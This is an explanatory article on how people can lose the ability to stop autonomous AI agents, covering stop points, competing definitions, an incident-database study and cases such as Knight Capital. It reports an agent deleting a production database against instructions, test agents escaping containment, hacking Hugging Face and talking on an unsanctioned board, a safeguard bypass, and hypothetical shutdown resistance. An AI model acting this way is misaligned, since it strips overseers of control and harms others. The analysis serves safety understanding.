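# Losing the ability to stop autonomous AI systems

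## What stopping an AI system involves

An autonomous AI system is a computer program that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies use such systems to write software, deal with customers, search records and move money. When a system goes wrong, its operators can ordinarily stop it by ending the program, withdrawing its passwords or cutting the power to the computer it runs on. Researchers and governments use the term "loss of control" for cases where these measures no longer work, or work only at enormous cost. The idea goes back to the first years of electronic computing, and people who use the term still disagree about what it covers.

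### Models, agents and autonomy

The core of such a system is a model, a very large mathematical function that a developer has fitted to great quantities of text and other data. This fitting, called training, produces a long list of numbers called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on releasing them, describes as the parameters that define the model's behaviour. The weights matter for stopping a model because they are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish this file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone on the internet can download its parameters; users can then alter the model and run it as they like. The developer can take down the download page but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

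A model on its own only receives text and returns text. If it returns a command to delete a folder, the folder isn't deleted until a second program reads the command and carries it out under someone's account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for firms whose agents work across company boundaries, calls this second program the harness. The model and the harness together make an agent. The harness gives the model some context, executes the action the model returns, sends the outcome back to the model, and repeats the process.

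An agent can be stopped because there is always other software between the model's output and its effect. Engineers can interrupt that software, and someone can close the account it runs under. But closing the chat window may not stop the agent, because the window is only where the user types, and the harness may be running on a server in another country.

Agents differ in autonomy, which is how far they act without a person approving their steps. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent with low autonomy pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints, and one with high autonomy proceeds by itself. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, collects several finer scales, including one that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Most agents fall short of the top level. The compendium also distinguishes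 autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent does on tests, but notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests. Confusing the two is a serious mistake when judging whether an agent can be stopped, because a mediocre agent with an administrator's password and no checkpoints may be much harder to stop in time than a highly capable one that asks before every deletion. Whoever sets up an agent determines much of its autonomy.

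### The five steps of a stop

Suppose a small accounting firm asks an agent to delete duplicate files from its shared drive one evening. The agent runs under the office manager's account. It marks the signed contracts in one folder as duplicates of files in an archive that no longer exists, and starts deleting them.

First, someone has to notice. Nobody is watching the drive at nine in the evening, so the first sign is an employee at home who cannot open a contract. Someone then has to decide that the agent is at fault and that stopping it is right. This can be hard to judge, because files also go missing for ordinary reasons, the firm did ask for deletions, and an interruption halfway through might leave the drive in a worse mess. Next, someone has to give the order in a way that reaches the agent, such as typing "stop", ending the process or ringing the person who runs the server. The order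 then has to take effect. A typed message may wait until the harness has finished its current batch, and the storage provider may already have a queue of four thousand deletions that will go through even if the agent is stopped. Finally, the activity has to stay stopped. If the office manager scheduled the clean-up for every evening, it starts again the next day, and if the agent handed half the folders to a second agent, the order did not reach the second one.

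Nothing in this story requires malice or unusual intelligence, and a similar case has occurred in real life. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Such an instruction is only more text for the model to process. If the account had lacked permission to delete, the same output would have had no effect.

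The steps in stopping a system can fail for different reasons. A fast agent may leave people no time to notice a problem and decide what to do. One that deletes ten thousand files in a minute has finished before the employee tries to open the first. A system may also block or delay its own shutdown because staying on helps it finish the task, so the order does nothing even if people noticed in time and decided correctly. If the system has been copied, an order ends only the copies it reaches. The decision to stop is harder when a firm depends on the agent to run its payroll, or when the only person who sees the contracts vanish is a trainee with no authority to touch the server. A remedy for one of these problems may be useless against another. A more reliable off switch, for example, does not help if the agent does its damage before anyone notices.

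The law has tended to treat stopping a system as a matter of pressing a switch. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, asks that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that this vocabulary hides the real difficulty, because stopping is an institutional practice that requires someone with authority to act on evidence, at a point from which the activity can be ended. Many parties share control of agents, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Even a slow machine that does not resist being stopped can keep running if people see the trouble and do not act. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, although there was a marked stop button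 beside them that any of them had the right to press. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

### Where the worry began

In a radio talk in May 1951, when few computers existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and imagined keeping them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He argued that people would feel humbled even if they could turn the machines off, and did not suggest that the switch would fail. A second text by Turing, published only after his death, cites Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) identifies this text as the only place where Turing mentioned loss of control, and adds that the machines in the novel never take over.

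A person may react too slowly to stop a machine, just as a driver with working brakes may still hit a wall. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was responding to the common belief that people can always intervene in the operation of a machine they have made. He granted that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but they might do so long after it had finished, too late for their criticism to be of use.

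Wiener treated human intervention as feedback. People need both a way to change the machine's course and the information to know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles may be sound but the patient cannot feel the position of his limbs and so cannot stand up. With a machine that handles data faster than its operators can, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example was a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner, bankrupt and left with a huge stock of unsold bottles, learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want.

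Part of Wiener's evidence was that checkers programs could beat the people who had written them after ten to twenty hours of practice. He took this as proof that learning machines escape their makers' complete control. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best-known of these programs, replied in *Science* that September. A machine is not a genie, he wrote, and "does not possess a will" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set, and that nothing comes out that was not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. The reprint omits the words "Wiener to the contrary" from the quoted sentence, but Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes them.

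Samuel's reply is a fair answer to Butler's prophecy, which Wiener had also invoked, that machines would dominate mankind. It does not answer Wiener's argument about the switch, which requires only that a machine be fast and its purpose carelessly stated. The bottle factory in Wiener's example has no will and does exactly what its owner programmed it to do. Samuel also concedes an exception for malfunctions, which are the very case in which people want a switch.

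Samuel made a better argument, reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). People must understand how to do something before they can make a machine do it, so their understanding, and with it their ability to control machines, has to grow as the machines advance. He thought someone was about as likely to build a brain-like machine that acted independently as every American was to have a heart attack on the same night. Wiener had already rejected the premise, because he thought automatic programming left designers without an effective grasp of how the machine reached its results. Later developments support Wiener on this point. Developers now train models instead of writing out their rules, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that developers cannot fully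 predict or control how a model will behave.

Neither man conceded. Samuel (1981), commenting on one of Wiener's earlier and calmer papers, still described the later Wiener as having "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, even while listing the fields that computers had entered contrary to Wiener's expectations. Wiener had moved towards a different danger. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the trouble was essentially "intellectual laziness", a readiness to leave decisions to the machine. If machines ever gained control that way, he said, it would be suicide, not assassination. By the mid-1960s the debate included both speed and dependence, and Wiener's remark that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together hints at resistance by machines. Copying was not part of the debate. Computers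 then filled rooms, and a program that misbehaved on one had few others to run on.

### What counts as losing control

"Loss of control" has no settled definition, although California's Senate Bill 53 lists it among the incidents that AI developers must report. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". The loosest definitions include a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which is also a fairly low threshold.

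The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control much more strictly. General-purpose AI systems must be operating "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this left it unclear whether a ruinously expensive recovery would count, which it does under the new wording. The report also distinguishes active loss, in which systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over so many decisions that their control wears away. It concentrates on active loss, which would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. In February 2026 its experts judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities.

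The Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, under the European Union's AI Act, describes the risk as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough, whether or not control can be regained. Stix and colleagues observe that the wiped-database incident therefore qualifies under the Code, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was simple.

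*The Loss of Control Playbook* proposes grading events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), instead of looking for a single threshold. From 130 works on the dangers of AI, it collects 40 scenarios that at least one existing definition of loss of control would cover, and keeps the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Those estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion, a figure taken from a 2011 United States government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as anything can be, with human extinction as the main example.

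Three invented cases show how much these definitions differ. In the first, a trading program built on a general-purpose model loses $400 million in an hour before staff disconnect it. In the second, a town's housing office has a chatbot that gives poor advice, and nobody bothers to switch it off. In the third, copies of an agent are running without an operator on rented computers in a dozen countries, and no one has a list of the copies.

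| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code of Practice | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway trading program | No: control returns within the hour | Yes: for an hour nobody could reliably direct it | Deviation |
| Chatbot nobody switches off | No; at most a small part of a passive loss | No, so long as staff can still correct it or shut it down | Deviation at most |
| Agent copied beyond recall | Yes | Yes | Depends on the damage |

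The trading program was clearly not stopped in time, but the strictest definition excludes it because people regained control after all the damage was done. Definitions based on whether people can regain control will tend to miss systems that do their damage quickly. A test of whether people can reliably control a system would include these cases, but it would also include every chatbot that disobeys an instruction.

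The office is negligent if it can switch the chatbot off but has not decided to. The problem is no longer only negligence if the office dismisses the staff who used to give the advice, because it can then regain control only by closing the service. The Safety Report, however, treats over-reliance mostly under a separate heading, as a risk to human autonomy.

The copied agent exposes a weakness in each scheme. If the copies only send nuisance email, severity is slight and persistence is close to the maximum, a combination that two separate axes should capture. But Stix and colleagues used one estimate of economic damage for both axes, because the two are nearly equivalent in the scenarios they plotted, so their chart has no place for an event that does little damage but cannot be stopped. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the Safety Report's definition and interprets it as covering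 only catastrophic and existential risks. That interpretation also excludes the nuisance copies, although the definition doesn't mention harm. If thousands of people run copies of an open-weight model that its maker cannot recall, the model is still not "outside of anyone's control" as long as each of them can switch off their own copy.

The Safety Report's wording is the most useful of the three for describing the end state, in which no one can stop a system without unacceptable losses. In less severe failures, a stop can come late, fail to take effect, or not last.

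All these definitions describe what the AI system does or what people can do to it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people can do for themselves. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who manages his fields well but cannot cook will still go hungry after a good harvest. To be in control, a person or group must be able to set and revise goals. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate goals that do not conflict with the main one. On this account, control always belongs to some person or group at a particular level, and they can lose it without any machine gaining it.

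The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening is close to the first steps of a stop, but considering people's goals changes the assessment of the three cases. The trading firm lost control for an hour, while the exchange around it may have kept control. The owner of the copied agent has lost control of it, but society has lost very little if it can still do everything it wants. The assessment of the housing office changes most. If its staff can no longer advise a tenant without the chatbot, they have lost control of their own work, even if the off switch works perfectly.

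This definition is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that, under it, the potential for such losses has long existed, at levels far below superhuman intelligence, so the definition cannot by itself identify a danger peculiar to advanced AI. But it does draw attention to whether people could still do the work without the system, which the other definitions leave aside. This determines whether people could accept the consequences of stopping it.

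## Where a running system can be halted, and how often that happens

How disruptive it is to stop an agent depends partly on where people stop it. The accounting firm whose agent is deleting signed contracts could end one program on one machine. In principle, someone could also switch off the whole data centre that houses the machine, which would interrupt every other business that depends on it. There are several more stop points between these two. As a rule, the further a stop point is from the agent, the more unrelated work it interrupts and the fewer people have the right to use it.

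### From the process to the power supply

The table lists the places where a system can be halted, from the innermost to the outermost. The times are approximate and cover only the technical step. Finding the person who holds the control can take much longer.

| Stop point | Who usually holds it | Time | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process, meaning the running harness | Whoever administers the machine | Seconds | Little beyond the agent's current task |
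| Credentials | The owner of the account or service the agent uses | Seconds, or an hour or so if access already granted has to expire | Every person and program using the same credentials |
| Provider account | The company hosting the model or the harness | Minutes to hours | Everything the customer runs under that account |
| Network connection | The firm, its internet provider or the service at the other end | Seconds to minutes | All other traffic on the connection |
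| Data-centre power | The data centre's operator | Minutes, or longer for an orderly shutdown | Every customer in the building |

All five work without the model's cooperation because they act on the software and equipment around it. A typed "stop" may work only if the model cooperates, and an agent can also obey such a command too readily. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

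The other stop points are independent of the agent only while it has no control over them. If the accounting firm has given its agent an administrator's password, the agent could restart the process or create a new account. Perez therefore argues that a stop has to use controls the agent cannot alter.

Ending the process means having the operating system terminate the harness. The agent then issues no new deletions, but the model keeps running, since it usually runs on another company's servers and serves that company's other customers. A colleague who hasn't heard what happened can restart the harness.

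Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give access to an account. Revoking them leaves the harness running but cuts off its access to the service. It may then retry, or use another tool that reaches the same files. The firm's agent works under the office manager's account, so revoking the credentials also locks out the office manager. A separate account for the agent would have avoided that and shown immediately who had made the deletions.

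An agent often depends on two providers, one hosting the model and one hosting the harness. If the model's host closes the account, the harness receives no further commands, but it may still be carrying out the last ones. If the harness's host closes the account, the agent stops, but so may anything else the customer runs under that account, such as its website or payroll.

Cutting the network separates the harness from outside services and, in most cases, from the model. The service at the other end can also cut the connection, without any access to the agent. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later. This kind of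 defence protects one target but doesn't stop the attacking program, which may turn to another.

Cutting the power is the last resort. Data centres have backup batteries and generators, so the utility alone may not be able to stop them. A sudden loss of power can also destroy logs that investigators would need, and it does not affect a harness in another building. The next stop point inward on Perez's list is the processors that run the model. Some researchers have proposed chips that work only while someone keeps renewing a licence, so the system would halt by default. Whoever decided on renewals would still need evidence for the decision, and none of the AI laws in Perez's survey covers the processors.

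Halting an agent at any stop point does not undo what it has already done elsewhere. Any emails it sent have gone out and any payments it made have reached their recipients, so someone has to correct each one separately.

### What agent products offer their users

Most people who use an agent have only the innermost of these controls, in whatever form its maker provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. It found none for four others, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, even though they carry out tasks on their own.

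The researchers based these figures on public material and on demonstrations they were able to try, but they did not test whether a stop button works. A product may also have a control that its maker never publicly documented. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

Some business platforms document a way to stop agents, but the customer can only stop all of them at once or withdraw the deployment. A firm with one faulty agent among forty then has to decide whether stopping it is worth losing the work of the other thirty-nine. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and receiving the result.

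A stop button also helps only if someone knows when to press it. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when customers reached their usage limit. At least six could start work on a trigger such as an incoming email and finish it without human involvement. Agents like the accounting firm's are therefore quite ordinary, and a firm may well learn that something is wrong only when an employee cannot open a file.

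Outsiders are even less able to stop an agent. A website can block an agent only if it can tell the agent's traffic from a person's. Seven of the 30 products published stable identifiers that would let websites do this, while six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The company that hosts a model can stop it for everyone at once, and in June 2026 one did. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, whose strong safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

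Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the company received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter contained no details of the security concern. It followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, but complied.

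The directive was aimed at some users and did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear. Anthropic removed both models from all users, by its account hundreds of millions of people, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

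Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post named after the company's announcement, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 that evening. The next attempt, at 9:59, returned an error message recommending an older model, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Perez cites a report by the news outlet Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the model down. If that period began when the directive arrived, Willison still had access about three hours after it ended. This is one user's log, and others may have lost access at different times.

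Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services, with the large cloud platforms to follow. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

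The episode is good evidence that a company can withdraw a centrally hosted model within hours, even one with a very large number of users. The conditions were favourable, though. Anthropic had not published the weights, so users had no copies to keep running. The company obeyed the order despite thinking it mistaken. Neither the model nor any agent built on it resisted, so the episode does not show whether a company could withdraw a system that did. The 4 hours and 38 minutes run from the order to its effect, and exclude the time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do about it.

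Withdrawing Fable 5 did not necessarily stop the agents that had been using it. Their harnesses were running on customers' machines and cloud accounts, and a customer could connect them to a different model. Nine of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index let users choose among models from several companies. Removing an agent's model may therefore interrupt the agent only briefly, though this hardly matters to a government worried about what that one model can do.

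### How often harmful systems are stopped

Perez also studied what usually happens when an AI system does harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents dating from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the rules to the other 1,400.

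For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight reports. They recorded whether the AI system was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by a procedure registered before it was applied to the whole collection, and excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, typically by the company that ran the system. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff built into the system, which is what most people think of as a "kill switch". Microsoft's 2016 decision to take its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist posts, was more typical.

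"Stop" has a fairly loose meaning in these figures. The study includes the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. The grounding took the aircraft out of use before a third crash, but it interrupted neither of the first two. Perez's rules exclude withdrawals made after a harm is complete, so the study lists a security robot that collided with a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016 as never stopped, although the mall docked its robots within days. Yet it counts Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests as a stop, although one of the company's cars had already killed a pedestrian. The distinction between those two cases seems unclear, and a different reading of "stop" would raise or lower the 80 per cent figure.

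The database also misses most successful interruptions, because there is usually nothing to report when an operator stops a faulty process before it harms anyone. The study therefore cannot show what share of all misbehaving systems people manage to stop. It shows that interruption was rare among the incidents that became public, most of which involved problems such as deepfakes, misinformation and biased classification.

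The figures also need care because AI models coded the incidents. Before any correction, the two models agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and in 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.46 for the first judgment and 0.32 for the second. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still modest. Perez also reviewed 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the coding in five. The main finding is more reliable than this may suggest. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, nothing stopped the system in 82.6 per cent.

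The judgments of feasibility need more caution. Neither the models nor Perez classed any incident as impossible to stop even in principle, but they counted a stop as possible even if it would have required technology that nobody had yet built. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. The study recorded legal or institutional authority as missing in 506 of these and technology in 126.

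COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of a legal gap. Critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and there was no technical obstacle to halting it, since a court only had to stop consulting it. But no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue.

The balance between the two kinds of gap depends on how autonomous the system is. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, and assistive if it supports a human decision.

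| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Stop absent for legal reasons | Stop absent for technical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

One coding rule accounts for many of the legal gaps among systems that are not agentic. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that the main things missing were a duty to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders. Both models gave this rule as a reason in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance could call those cases technical. The legal share would then fall from 80 per cent to about 41 per cent, reversing the overall finding. Perez acknowledges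 that the result depends heavily on this classification. The safest conclusion is that for many harms, someone could have stopped the system but nobody had clear authority to require it.

For agentic systems, the deepfake rule matters much less, and technical gaps outnumber legal ones six to one. But the numbers are small, and Perez did not plan this comparison in advance. The models also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. The higher rate of stops among agentic systems has the same weakness, and Perez leaves open whether the rate is higher because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

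Almost none of the failures happened because the system resisted. Perez found two such cases in 1,213, and neither is a clear example of a system avoiding being switched off. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco, but the study records that a built-in cutoff did stop it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, and continued despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. They were trying to change its answers, not to shut it down. The collection ends in May 2026, so it does not include the escape of OpenAI's agents two months later.

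The agentic systems mostly lacked a way to detect danger while there was still time to act. Of their 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents of the kind that might delete a firm's contracts. In 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. The car had brakes that could be used without anyone's permission, but no system on board could recognise the trailer in time to apply them.

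## When systems act faster than people can intervene

A supervised system can do great damage without resisting anyone if nobody stops it in time, as in the Tesla crash. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analyse such failures with a method from safety engineering that treats supervision as a feedback loop, as Wiener did. They emphasise that an AI system may work exactly as its developers trained it to and still cause a loss if the controls around it are inadequate. Controls can be inadequate simply because they are slow. If an overseer's information is twenty minutes old, they are ordering a stop based on a situation that has already changed.

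### How delay turns into damage

The harm a system does before it stops is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the total delay:

harm ≈ rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to give the order + time for the order to take effect)

Suppose the accounting firm's agent deletes 50 signed contracts a minute. An employee notices after 30 minutes, and the office manager needs another 10 to decide that the agent is at fault. Reaching the person who runs the server takes 15 minutes, and queued deletions continue for 5 more. Over the full 60 minutes, the firm loses 3,000 contracts. A switch that stopped the deletions instantly would have saved 250 of them, while an alarm that alerted the employee within one minute would have saved 1,450.

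If the agent worked ten times as fast, 30,000 contracts would be lost in the same hour. To keep the loss at 3,000, people would have to finish all four steps in six minutes. Faster computers do not help the office manager decide sooner, so each minute of human delay leads to greater losses as agents speed up.

The formula assumes that damage accumulates at a steady rate, which is often wrong. An agent that gains access to more systems as it runs does more damage per minute over time. If the harm comes from one irreversible act, such as a single large payment to a fraudster, a stop is useless unless it comes before the act. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the activity resumes after a stop and does further damage until it is stopped again.

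### Knight Capital in 2012

In one well-documented case of this kind, ordinary trading software ran out of control at Knight Capital, an American broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes what happened on 1 August 2012. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

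In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started running the function again, with no working counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

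Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy. These unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute during the 45 minutes the server ran. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million on them, an average of a little over $10 million for each of those minutes, but the actual loss depended on what it cost to get rid of the positions. As a rough guide, stopping the server after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

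Starting at 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the order router and described an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. But the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. The firm had no procedures for such an incident, and it stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the fault. People had noticed near the start that something was wrong, so Knight seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the fault.

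The account had a limit of $2 million. If its positions grew at the average pace, they passed that limit in less than a second. No person could have reacted that quickly. Software could have, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. The firm's main monitoring screen gave no automatic alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy, so anyone watching had to remember the limit and compare it with an out-of-date figure.

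Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so the firm knew the technique. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, about as much as the fault had cost it every 70 seconds.

### Automatic limits

Exchanges already had limits that acted without waiting for a person. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official findings, reports that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts (bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index) between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. Other sellers were also far more active than usual. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule on the CME exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came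 forward and the price began to recover.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had a stake in that conclusion, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well.

Nobody could have noticed the trouble, discussed it and ordered a pause that quickly. The exchange had set the conditions for a pause in advance, when people had time to think, so the software only had to check whether those conditions were met. Programs that halt an activity this way are called circuit breakers, after the device that cuts the current in an overloaded electrical circuit.

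This circuit breaker covered only one contract. At about the same time, a second crisis began in ordinary shares, for which regulators and exchanges later introduced similar pauses. The circuit breaker also did not stop the selling program, which kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising. The advisory committee warned that a five-second pause might be too short if major news broke.

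A circuit breaker needs a measurable quantity and a limit set in advance. The measurement has to be current and trigger the stop directly, which Knight's $2 million limit did not do. Stopping must also be reasonably safe. Traders can usually wait five seconds, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the records unusable.

Some of the harm agents do can be measured this way. A firm can limit how much money an agent spends, how many messages it sends or how many files it deletes. If the accounting firm allowed 200 deletions an hour, its agent would reach the limit in four minutes, without anyone having to notice. But the same limit would interrupt a legitimate clean-up, and it would not stop an agent that deleted 150 irreplaceable contracts and nothing else, because it counts a signed contract the same as a duplicate. A person or another AI system has to examine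 what an agent is doing to judge whether it has gone beyond what its user asked.

### Why people notice late

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double steps. A person who supervises a reliable agent has a similar job. After approving five hundred harmless actions, the supervisor has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless and will probably check it less carefully. Supervisors may therefore pay less attention as agents become more reliable.

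People also tend to trust automation more than they should. They may accept a system's output when other evidence contradicts it, or take the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well. At Knight, someone checking the monitoring screen could have been falsely reassured by figures that lagged behind the trading.

Legislators have nonetheless relied heavily on human monitors. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Green found that the policies depend on people being able to do this job, while the evidence suggests they cannot. Requiring oversight can then reassure the public about a faulty algorithm and let the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and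 show evidence that the planned oversight works. Many of the algorithms in this debate advise officials on individual cases, which gives the officials at least some time to think, whereas a person monitoring a fast agent has the same weaknesses and less time.

Even an alert and sceptical monitor may have too much to read. The clearest example is from July 2026, when agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the episode for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. From the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or nine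 or ten a minute, day and night.

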